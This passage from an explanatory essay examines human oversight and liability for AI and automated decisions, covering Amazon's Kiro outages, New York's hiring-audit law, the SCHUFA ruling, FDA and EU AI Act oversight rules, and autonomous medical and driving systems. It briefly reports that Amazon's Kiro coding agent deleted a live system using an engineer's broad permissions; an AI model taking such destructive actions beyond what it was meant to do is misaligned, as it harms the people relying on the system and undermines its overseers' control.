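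Amazon had a commercial reason to clear Kiro of blame, since it sells the tool by subscription. Its managers had also set a goal for 80% of developers to use AI for coding every week. Quinn (2026), a consultant who helps companies cut their AWS bills, argues in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* that Amazon sacrificed its engineers' reputations to protect its AI tool. He says he can't recall AWS publicly demanding that a newspaper correct its coverage of an ordinary outage. That suggests Amazon was unusually sensitive about AI, but it isn't evidence that anyone kept the engineer in the process to blame them.

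The engineer fits Elish's definition of a moral crumple zone only loosely, because Amazon never named them and the press was harsher on Amazon. Nor were they a liability sink, because Amazon made Kiro, deployed it and employed the engineer, so it kept all the liability whoever made the mistake. An outside company that used Kiro would be in a different position. Amazon told The Decoder that Kiro "puts developers in control" and that users have to configure which actions it can take, and it would presumably say the same to a customer whose environment Kiro had deleted.

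### A sign-off rule that Amazon denies

In March 2026, Amazon's shopping website and app went down for nearly six hours. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* described an internal briefing note about a "trend of incidents" in recent months. The factors listed in the note included "Gen-AI assisted changes" and new uses of AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established". The newspaper also reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge, said junior and mid-level engineers would now have to get a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change.

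The sign-off rule was the part of the story that spread. Ars Technica headlined its 2026 article *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes*.

Amazon denied that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It said only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, and none involved code written by AI. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon again cited user error, but this time added that its own systems had let the error spread further than it should have.

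The documents don't fully support this reply. According to the Financial Times, which saw both versions of the briefing note, someone deleted its reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). Other internal documents described "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the shop. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that this was a 90-day programme covering about 335 critical systems.

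Both sides could be telling the truth. Amazon might have tightened approval for every change to its critical systems, which would not strictly be a rule for engineers using AI. Or Treadwell might have proposed the sign-off and then dropped it. Without the rule itself, there is no way to know how many changes needed a senior signature, or whether any did.

### Time, information and access

Before March, Amazon had already added reviewers in response to the Kiro outage, listing "mandatory peer review for production access" among its new safeguards. This is slightly puzzling if a second approval was already the normal rule, as the Financial Times reported. Perhaps engineers with broad permissions could get around the old rule, in which case making it mandatory was a real improvement.

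Amazon has not published how much time it gives these reviewers, and there is reason to doubt that it is enough. The company cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. Several engineers told the Financial Times that their teams had been handling more urgent incidents each day since the cuts, though Amazon disputes that job losses caused more outages. Quinn objects that the peer-review rule depends on the people Amazon has been laying off.

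AI also gives reviewers more to read. If engineers produce 25% more changes, as Anthropic reports for auto mode users, a reviewer with the same hours has 20% less time for each one. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with code written by agents. A senior engineer probably spots more mistakes per minute than a junior one, but is also likely to be busier.

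Reviewers need different knowledge depending on what they are approving. In the wiki incident, a senior engineer who read the proposed change might have seen nothing wrong unless they also knew that the advice behind it was out of date. Kiro's deletion was an action on a live system, so a reviewer might never have seen it under a rule that covered only code changes. Peer review of production access fits that case better, because the engineer needs approval before getting the access that makes the damage possible. The reviewer also makes one decision about access instead of many about commands. But if the agent then inherits all of the engineer's permissions, the reviewer has to foresee what it might do with them.

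Amazon blamed the December outage on access that was too broad, so the obvious remedy was to narrow it, for instance by giving Kiro its own account that cannot delete live systems. Amazon mentions "numerous safeguards" but has publicly named only peer review and staff training. It has not said whether an agent working for an engineer still gets all of that engineer's permissions.

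## Laws that depend on whether a person made the decision

Amazon decided for itself when a second engineer had to approve a change. In hiring, lending and medicine, the law can give a firm a reason to involve a person, because some duties apply only when software makes the decision or has the most influence on it. If those duties are expensive and almost any human involvement removes them, a nominal approver saves the firm money. (The insurance laws that require a doctor's signature work differently, because an insurer can't issue a medical denial without the doctor.)

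### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates for a job or promotion. Employers that use such software must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using it.

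The auditor calculates *impact ratios*, which compare how often the tool selects different groups. In an example from the city's rules, a tool selects 43.6% of Black applicants and 51.7% of white applicants, the most selected group, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. The law sets no minimum ratio, but under a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests that a selection method may be discriminatory. An employer that publishes a ratio that low may be giving rejected candidates evidence for a lawsuit.

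An employer has none of these duties if its tool falls outside the legal definition. Under City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), a tool counts only if the employer uses it "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's final rule limits that phrase to three situations:

1. The employer relies solely on the tool's output.
2. The employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion.
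3. The employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgement.

In *CDT Comments on NYC AEDT proposed rules* (2022), the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that the city's draft rule interpreted the law too narrowly.

Suppose an employer ranks applicants by a formula that weights the software's score at 40%, an interview at 30% and a work sample at 30%. The tool is covered. If the employer weights all three equally, the tool is no longer covered, although the software and the applicants are the same. The employer doesn't have to show that an interviewer ever disagreed with the software.

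Often there is no formula. A recruiter might receive 1,000 applications ranked by software, read the first 50 and fill the job. The employer can say that the recruiter weighed each candidate's merits, which is true of the 50. The ranking alone decided the outcome for the other 950, so on a strict reading the law should apply. But an applicant can't tell how far down the list the recruiter read.

### What the missing audits show

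In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers for the audits and notices that the law requires, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports what they found:

| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without jobs open there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
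| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Some of the 18 employers had posted the same report from a shared software supplier, so there were only 13 different reports. Eleven employers had posted both an audit and a notice.

The researchers explain why the figures can't show that about 95% of the employers were breaking the law. An employer with no audit online may not use hiring software, may have decided that its software is outside the definition, or may still be looking for an auditor. The students didn't apply for jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers emailed to applicants. They could also have missed published audits. Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, found only five companies' audits in the law's first months, although the Cornell researchers had found 14 employers' audits within a month of the law taking effect.

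The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't. They contacted employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them, which could be true for any of the 23.

One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also found employers avoiding the tools altogether. This is lawful, and one would expect no notice from such an employer.

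There is better evidence that some firms withheld audits they should have published. In a companion study, auditors said clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post the audit. The auditors also thought many tools on the market had impact ratios below 0.8, yet only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were that low. One employer had taken down a report that showed low ratios for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool. The maximum penalty of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, which could be less than the cost of a discrimination case.

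The law lets a firm claim human discretion without proving it, and some firms had a financial reason to make that claim. This does not show that any firm kept a recruiter in the process to escape the law.

A later study by Metaxa and co-authors (2025) found 116 audits published by early November 2024. They collected every audit they could find instead of sampling employers, so the number doesn't show whether compliance had improved.

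### How the city enforced it

New York State's Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The staff also found that 75% of their test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the department.

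Timko and Schmidt point out in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these 32 companies had all published audits. The department had therefore checked only employers that accepted that the law applied to them, so its review could not have found one that wrongly claimed human discretion.

The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But it relied mainly on complaints, and rejected candidates seldom know that software ranked them, let alone how much the ranking counted. The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including more interviews and demonstrations of the tools, but declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about.

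Enforcement in New York City may increase. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner with a record of aggressive enforcement, a larger budget and a new research division, and lists algorithmic decisions among the department's early priorities. Investigators could test an employer's claim that people used discretion by comparing the software's rankings with the list of people the employer interviewed.

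### The EU's Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A firm may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person contest the decision and have a human intervene.

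As in the UK, the article still covers a decision that gets only a token review. Guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018 say the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

Uber deactivated the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud and said that its staff had reviewed the cases. A Dutch district court accepted this in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023, finding that Uber had not shown that the human involvement was much more than symbolic. A court can therefore examine whether the human review a firm claims was meaningful.

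The SCHUFA case raised a harder problem, because one company ran the software and another made the decision. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, calculates how likely a person is to repay a loan and sells the score to banks. After a bank refused a loan to a woman whom the court papers call OQ, she asked SCHUFA to explain her score. SCHUFA told her the score and the general method but kept the details secret, and argued that its customers made the lending decisions.

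In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to lend. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused loans to applicants with poor scores.

The judges wanted someone to be able to give OQ the explanation she had a right to. If only the bank's refusal had counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain its score, and the bank, which had not calculated the score, could not have explained it. The court therefore treated the score as the decision, which placed the duty to explain on SCHUFA, the company that understood the software. SCHUFA keeps that duty even if a bank employee signs the refusal, as long as the score has in practice settled the matter.

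The SCHUFA ruling is much less favourable to a nominal approver than New York's rule, because it depends on how the bank uses the score in practice, regardless of the weight the bank gives it on paper. Parties can still dispute what counts as drawing strongly on a score. SCHUFA responded that its customers generally found the score important but not decisive on its own.

Agreement rates are more useful here than for measuring the quality of a review. If a bank refuses 99% of applicants with low scores and accepts 99% of those with high ones, that is fairly good evidence that the score determines its decisions, even if every decision is correct. It isn't conclusive, because a loan officer who studied each file independently might reach the same answers. Records of what the officer read, and for how long, would help show whether that happened.

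### Clinical software that a doctor can check

American law has a similar rule for medical software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally regulates software that helps to diagnose or treat patients as a medical device, and the maker may need FDA clearance to sell it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that makes recommendations to health professionals. One condition is that the professional can "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the recommendation itself.

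The test applies to what the maker intends the software to allow. If a tool shows a doctor the guideline and patient data behind its advice, the maker can meet this condition even if every doctor accepts the advice without reading it. The exemption gives makers a good reason to supply information, which is one of the four things a real review needs, but it doesn't require hospitals to give doctors time to use it.

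The exemption mainly covers tools that work from records and published medical knowledge. It doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so the software used to read mammograms and brain scans in the automation-bias experiments would not qualify.

In guidance from 2022, the FDA read the exemption narrowly. Software that gave the doctor one specific recommendation instead of a choice of options was a device. So was software for urgent decisions, because a doctor in a hurry has no time to review its reasoning. In revised guidance from January 2026, the FDA still counted urgency against an exemption, but said it would not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

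This change is partly reasonable, because forcing the maker to list two bad alternatives when only one treatment makes sense doesn't make the doctor think harder. However, the maker decides when only one option is appropriate, and a single answer is probably easier to accept without checking than a list.

Makers don't have to register exempt software with the FDA, so it is hard to tell how they use the exemption. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, found that in a range of clinical scenarios, two popular general-purpose language models readily gave the kind of advice that would make them medical devices. A maker can intend its product to support a doctor's judgement but have little control over what the product recommends.

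Being able to check the software's reasoning also doesn't help when the software misses something. In 2021 Wong and colleagues published a test of a widely used sepsis-warning tool from Epic, a maker of medical-records software. The tool missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In those cases, a doctor has no warning to review. The FDA's 2022 guidance lists sepsis alerts among the functions it regulates as devices.

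### California's limits on automated firing

On 30 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act. It takes effect on 1 July 2027 and covers discipline and dismissal, but not hiring. According to National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*, an employer may not rely "solely" on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If it relies "primarily" on the system, a person must corroborate the decision. The employer may not use the system's output if that person can't corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

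This requires more than a signature, but how much more is uncertain. PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* reports that a manager must support the software's output with other evidence, such as performance reviews. The wording that National Law Review quotes is looser, because it lets the reviewer use either the data behind the output or "other relevant corroborating or supporting information". If software recommended firing a warehouse worker for scanning too few parcels, a manager could confirm the low count from the same data and never find out that the scanner was broken.

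The Act doesn't define "primarily relies", so an employer that calls the software one factor among several may not need a reviewer. It would also avoid having to give the worker a written notice, which National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* explains must say that the employer relied primarily on software and that a person corroborated the result. Employers therefore have a reason to understate the software's role. The Act isn't in force yet, so there is no evidence of whether they will.

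A dismissed worker is better placed to challenge such a claim than a rejected applicant, because the worker knows the job and may have years of good reviews. ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* lists the state's labor commissioner, its attorney general and local prosecutors as possible enforcers of the Act.

Laws in other states are harder to avoid by adding a human approver, because they can cover software even when a person makes the final decision. Colorado's law covers technology that "materially influence[s]" an important decision, according to Sheppard's *The Machine Learning Curve* (2026). Connecticut's covers output that is a "substantial factor", meaning that it meaningfully alters the outcome. But employers still have to estimate how much the software mattered, and Colorado has had trouble defining its test. Colorado's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but a federal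 court has stayed enforcement while it considers a challenge by xAI.

### Rules that describe the review itself

Newsom had vetoed a broader version of the California bill in October 2025. One of his reasons was that the state's forthcoming privacy rules would partly cover employers that relied solely on automation (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*).

Businesses must comply with those rules on automated decisions from January 2027. Like Article 22, the rules apply only where technology replaces a human decision or substantially does so. The difference is that the California Privacy Protection Agency spelled out what a person has to do before their involvement counts. They must:

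- know how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision.

An employer that wants to avoid the duties to notify people, explain the decision and let them opt out must therefore provide a competent reviewer with real authority. This gives employers a reason to improve human review, provided that somebody checks. The definition sets no minimum time, but a regulator could reasonably doubt that anyone had analysed a file in the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors spent on each claim. Earlier drafts also covered technology that substantially *facilitated* a human decision, but the agency dropped this after businesses objected.

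The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Article 14 requires the maker to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. For systems that remotely identify people by their faces or other physical traits, two people normally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to support them.

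Both articles were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in areas such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Nobody yet knows how firms will behave under these duties.

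The two articles cover information and authority well. "Support" could include time, but neither article sets a minimum amount, protects an overseer from a manager who dislikes refusals, or requires anyone to measure the share of errors that overseers catch. Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act, on users' complaints, is similarly vague.

Human involvement can also take a system outside the AI Act's high-risk rules. Under Article 6(3), a system in one of the listed areas is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work for a human assessment and doesn't materially influence the result. The maker decides whether this applies and has to document its reasoning. The exception is narrower than New York's definition, because a system that profiles people is always high-risk, and a tool that scores job applicants would usually be profiling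 them.

### Oversight duties and liability

A law can require a competent reviewer without specifying who pays when the review fails. A regulator can fine a deployer that breaches Article 26 of the EU AI Act, but the fine doesn't compensate people the system harmed. They need a separate claim, such as one for negligence, discrimination or product liability. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive that would have made it easier to sue over breaches of the Act, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

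The connection is strongest for physical harm. Under the EU's revised product liability rules, a court presumes a product is defective if it breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. A patient might therefore use a breach of Article 14 against the maker of diagnostic software. A rejected job applicant could not, because the rules cover injury and damage to property or data, not the loss of a job.

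Complying with an oversight duty doesn't necessarily protect a firm from liability. Local Law 144 expressly preserves candidates' right to sue, so publishing an audit under it doesn't prevent a discrimination claim. American discrimination law applies to selection methods whether a person or a computer operates them. The company that makes the software may also be liable. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a rejected applicant claims that Workday's screening software discriminated against him. In 2024 a federal judge let him argue that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, although the employers were formally responsible for hiring.

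Some of the new state laws deal with liability directly. Sheppard reports that in Connecticut an employer can't defend itself against a discrimination complaint by saying it used automated technology. Colorado's law bars contract terms that would indemnify a maker or deployer against claims over discriminatory use of the technology. That does more than a human review requirement to keep the cost from falling on someone else.

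The AI Act requires the deployer to pick an overseer, train them and give them the power to disregard the system, but it doesn't make the overseer personally liable. If the system causes harm, a claimant could still cite the training and authority as evidence that the overseer should have prevented it. Whether that argument works will depend on each country's negligence law.

### Does requiring oversight make matters worse?

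Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, thinks that requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people can't reliably do what the policies expect of them, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms. Officials can answer an objection to an algorithm by pointing to the person who will check it, and the blame for a failure then shifts from those who bought or built the system to that person.

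A ruling by Wisconsin's Supreme Court fits his second point. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a defendant objected that a judge had considered a score from a secret commercial formula that estimated his risk of reoffending. The court allowed judges to use such scores as long as they did not determine the sentence. So the court accepted a formula that the defendant could not inspect partly because the judge kept discretion over the sentence. The case doesn't show that Wisconsin would have abandoned the scores without that safeguard, and evidence of what would have happened without human oversight would be hard to obtain for any of the 41 policies.

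Green wants to reverse the burden of proof. Before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it would have to show that using one is appropriate and produce evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed. The public could then review the plan and reject it. The proposal suits public bodies better than private firms, which don't usually seek public approval for their software, but a regulator could demand the same evidence from a firm.

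Legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier make a narrower criticism in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025). Article 14 names automation bias and requires makers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that this is enough, for three reasons. Being aware of a bias doesn't necessarily prevent it. The duty falls mainly on the maker, although the deployer controls many of the causes, such as workload and training. The duty is also hard to enforce, because a regulator who sees that an overseer accepted a wrong output can't easily tell whether the cause was bias or an honest error.

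The evidence on coding agents supports the first reason, since developers who knew of security problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, adds that bias can build up with use. In his research, people came to rely more on systems that gave them direct answers, and then became worse at noticing even obvious errors. If bias does build up this way, a warning during training could wear off as the overseer gains experience.

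Laux and Ruschemeier want to keep oversight. They propose that the technical standards makers will use to comply with the AI Act should refer to current research on automation bias. Laux also co-wrote two papers that defend oversight, so the critics and defenders overlap.

Gaube and colleagues define effective oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. By that definition, appointing an overseer does not show that oversight is effective. They also argue that having one person check individual outputs is only one form of oversight. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct a single report, a developer might watch for a gradual decline in accuracy over thousands of scans, and a compliance officer might use patients' reports to order retraining. Much of the evidence that oversight fails concerns people in the radiologist's position. The developer has more time and can see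 a pattern that no single scan reveals, but sees it too late to help the patients whose scans revealed it. This division of labour is sensible, but Gaube and colleagues offer a framework and concede that the conditions for effective oversight are not yet understood.

The second paper, *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026), deals with AI agents that take too many small actions for anyone to review. They propose that a person set the rules beforehand, including when the agent must stop and ask. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for a research leader. She would specify which topics are confidential and which messages it must pass to her, then inspect its records and revise the rules. They say this arguably satisfies Article 14.

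Under their proposal, the person who sets the rules must answer for what the agent does even if she was not at fault, because she had an earlier chance to take precautions. They mean moral answerability, not a duty to pay damages. She would have more control than someone approving messages every few seconds. But if she can't tell how the agent will interpret her rules, she could still be blamed for behaviour that the maker was better able to predict.

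The defenders can accept most of what Green says about badly designed review. In practice, they disagree with Green about what a deployer must prove, and when. Under Article 26, a bank that buys a credit-scoring system will have to appoint trained staff with the authority to override it. Under a test like Green's, the bank would first have to show that those staff catch the system's mistakes, for example by planting wrong scores in a trial and counting how many they stop.

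## Narrow systems whose makers accept the liability

A few AI systems in medicine and driving work without a human approving each result, so their makers have to show that the software is safe by itself. Some makers have also agreed to pay if it fails. These systems have unusually tight limits. Liability may have made their makers careful, but safety regulators or the state of the technology could also explain the limits.

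### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy, and doctors can often prevent blindness if they find the damage early. Fewer than half of American patients with diabetes get eye exams as often as recommended. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, which looks for the disease in photographs that staff take at a primary care clinic. It was the first diagnostic AI that the FDA allowed to work without a clinician also interpreting the image or the result.

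The software checks only whether a patient has more than mild retinopathy or a related swelling of the retina. It gives no result if the photographs are too poor to judge. The FDA authorised it for people aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. Patients who test positive go to an eye specialist, so a false alarm leads to an unnecessary appointment but not directly to treatment.

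Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested it on 900 patients at ten clinics. Existing staff took the photographs after four hours' training, and a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin established who had the disease. For the 819 patients with complete results, the software did as follows:

| Patient's condition | Software detected disease | Software did not | Total |
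|---|---|---|---|
| More than mild retinopathy | 173 | 25 | 198 |
| None or mild | 65 | 556 | 621 |

After statistical adjustment, its *sensitivity*, the share of diseased patients it detected, was 87.2%. Its *specificity*, the share of patients without the disease it correctly cleared, was 90.7%. Both beat the targets of 85% and 82.5% that the researchers had discussed with the FDA in advance. Sensitivity is equivalent to a catch rate, which most deployers of human review never measure but the maker had to measure before selling the system.

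The software missed 25 patients, but it found 37 of the 38 whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease. In earlier studies that Abràmoff and colleagues cite, eye specialists who examined patients directly detected 33% to 73% of cases by the same standard. Those studies involved different patients, so the comparison is rough. Abràmoff founded the company that makes the software, although the preset targets and the outside reading centre left less room for bias.

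A narrow task has drawbacks. The software gave no result for 33 patients because of poor images, and ten of them had the disease. It also doesn't look for other eye conditions, so it did not refer six patients who had an enlarged optic disc cup, a possible sign of glaucoma. The researchers estimated that about two of the six had some form of glaucoma.

### What the maker agreed to pay for

According to Imaging Technology News, IDx bought liability insurance to cover injuries to patients. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 review, says that the manufacturer assumes contractual liability in place of clinicians, and calls this "innovative but exceptional". In *The AMA paves the way for AI innovation with new policy recommendations*, the company, now named Digital Diagnostics, welcomes the American Medical Association's view that makers of autonomous AI have a particular responsibility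 to manage liability.

This promise does differ from the disclaimers that other makers of medical software use, but it may expose the maker to less liability than it seems to. The FDA authorised the software knowing that it would miss about one case in eight, so a missed case doesn't by itself prove that anything was wrong with it. A patient could also still sue the clinic, for instance for using the software on the wrong patients or failing to pass on a positive result. A patient with undetected glaucoma might have no claim against anyone, because the maker never offered to look for it and no doctor examined the photographs.

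The narrow task probably makes the promise to accept liability easier to insure. An insurer that knows the error rate on a defined group of patients can estimate how many cases the software will miss. It would have much less information for estimating the errors of a general chatbot that answers any medical question.

The maker accepts liability and still sells the product. The 2026 review cites the maker's figure of more than 1,000 clinics, and Medical Device Network reports installations at nine Labcorp patient centres in Alabama. These counts don't show how many patients are screened. According to a Digital Diagnostics brochure, clinics can bill for the test under a dedicated code.

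### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022. According to Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*, the system picks out adult chest X-rays with no abnormal findings and signs off their reports automatically. Radiologists read the rest. Hardian Health's *Autonomous Radiology AI* reasonably calls this "partial autonomy".

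Oxipit set the software to clear an X-ray only when its confidence is extremely high. In Startup Reporter's *ChestLink AI Will See You Now*, Oxipit's Gediminas Peksys said that the software would initially report on about 30% of cases. Oxipit (2022) announced that a Finnish study of 10,000 X-rays had found a sensitivity of 99.8% and a specificity of 36.4%, with no critical findings missed. The announcement describes these as rates for identifying normal X-rays, but they make sense only as rates for detecting abnormal ones. If a hospital took 1,000 X-rays and half were abnormal, the software would, at those rates, clear 182 normal X-rays and one abnormal one, and send the other 817 to radiologists.

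Hospitals introduce the software in stages. Oxipit first runs it on old X-rays, then runs it alongside the radiologists and compares its reports with theirs. The software reports by itself only after these stages, with periodic audits. According to MedImaging, the software had processed more than 500,000 X-rays under supervision before certification.

Auditors who check a sample have more time for each X-ray than someone who signs every report, but they need a large sample to find rare errors. If one in every 1,000 clearances is wrong, auditors who check 500 will find no errors about 61% of the time. Audits are therefore better for detecting a sharp decline in accuracy than for protecting individual patients.

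Removing the human approver doesn't automatically make the maker accept liability. There seems to be no public statement of who would pay if ChestLink cleared an X-ray that showed a tumour. No radiologist would have signed the report, so the patient would have to show that the hospital was careless in choosing or auditing the software, or that the product was defective.

In Hardian Health's *Clinician in the AI Loop*, the consultant Ankeet Tanna argues that makers of medical AI use a clinician's review as "a crutch" to move risk from their products to the users, and that the review can also keep a device in a lower regulatory class. He wants makers to gather enough evidence to let doctors rely on the software directly. Hardian advises such makers, including Oxipit, so it has an interest in autonomous products. But Tanna's explanation matches Lawton and colleagues' point that clinical support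 tools have a cheaper route to market.

### What happened to Mercedes's Drive Pilot

Drive Pilot was a Level 3 system, one step above Tesla's supervised Autopilot. The driver could legally look away while the car drove, but had to take over when alerted. According to ArenaEV's *Mercedes-Benz pauses US L3 Drive Pilot to focus on new tech*, the system worked in the US only on specific highways in California and Nevada, at speeds below 40 mph, in daylight and clear weather, and with a car in front to follow. Drivers had ten seconds to respond to a request to take over, according to EVMagz, whereas Uber's test car alerted its driver 0.2 seconds before impact. At 40 mph a car covers nearly 590 feet in ten seconds, and Drive Pilot had to keep driving safely until the driver was ready.

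When Mercedes introduced Drive Pilot, news reports said the company would accept liability for crashes the system caused while it was driving. It's unclear how far this went beyond a carmaker's ordinary liability for a defective product. WardsAuto describes Level 3 as a system in which "the vehicle assumes legal responsibility for driving", but a car can't pay damages, so a company or an insurer has to. Drivers who ignored a request to take over could presumably still be at fault.

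Mercedes withdrew the system after little more than two years on sale in the United States. *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* (Dnistran, January 2026) reported that Mercedes had "temporarily scrapped" it. WardsAuto reports that the updated S-Class will instead have MB.Drive Assist Pro, which works in city traffic and across the country. It is a Level 2 system, like Autopilot.

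According to EVMagz, the German newspaper Handelsblatt gave high costs, technical complexity and limited demand as the reasons. S&P Global (2026) reports that BMW is also dropping its Level 3 system from the updated 7 Series and that Stellantis shelved a planned one in 2025. BMW's head of research and development, Joachim Post, said demand was too low to make the technology profitable.

Liability may have contributed. Internet Info Agency (2026) says, without giving a source, that carmakers' legal liability created cost pressure. But Mercedes is developing a Level 3 system for speeds of up to 81 mph, which it probably wouldn't do if it found the liability intolerable.

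### Immunity for the person in the driving seat

Mercedes chose to sell a car whose driver could look away. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further by making the person in the driving seat a "user-in-charge", who isn't criminally liable for how the car drives while an authorised self-driving feature is on. An "authorised self-driving entity", which may be the carmaker, is legally responsible for the driving system.

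The immunity can continue after the person takes back control. If the car drifts towards oncoming traffic and then hands over control, the person is still protected from prosecution for an offence that results from what the car did, provided that they then drove as a careful and competent driver would. This keeps someone who takes over in the last seconds from becoming a moral crumple zone, at least in the criminal courts.

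In general, the immunity ends if the car has asked the person to take over and the time allowed has run out. It also doesn't cover unpaid tolls, or someone who tampers with the car to use the feature where it isn't authorised. A user-in-charge must still be fit and qualified to drive. A person who claims the immunity must prove that the feature was on, so the case could depend on the car's records.

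The immunity applies only to criminal offences. For damages, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer pay the victim of a crash caused by a listed self-driving car. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

The immunity doesn't appear to be in force yet. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports that rules for self-driving taxis and buses took effect in May 2026. From January 2027, companies cannot market a car as "self-driving" or "autonomous" unless it is officially listed or authorised as such. In October 2026, techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* noted that Parliament still had to approve the safety principles for authorising cars. Mondaq's *A Guide For Businesses Considering Self-driving Fleets* gives 2027 as the government's target for full implementation.

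The marketing rule gives carmakers a reason to accept the arrangement, because they can advertise a car as self-driving only if it meets the standard for driving without a human monitor.

### When software counts as a product

EU law can hold makers liable whether or not they accept liability. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, even when used over the internet, and the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. An injured person has to prove a defect, the harm and the link between them, but not that the maker was careless. If the technology is too complex for the person to prove the defect or the link, a court can presume it once the person shows that it is likely.

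The rule on third parties matters most for approvers. If a defect and someone else's mistake together cause harm, the mistake does not reduce the maker's liability to the victim. For example, if a careless doctor approves a wrong result from defective diagnostic software, the patient can still claim the full loss from the maker. Depending on national law, the maker may then be able to recover part of that sum from the doctor or the hospital.

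After the Key Largo crash, Tesla's compensatory damages covered only its own third of the fault. Under the EU rule, the victims beside the parked car could have claimed all their compensation from the maker if the car was defective. A court may reduce the maker's liability if the injured person was careless, so the inattentive driver might have received less if he had been hurt.

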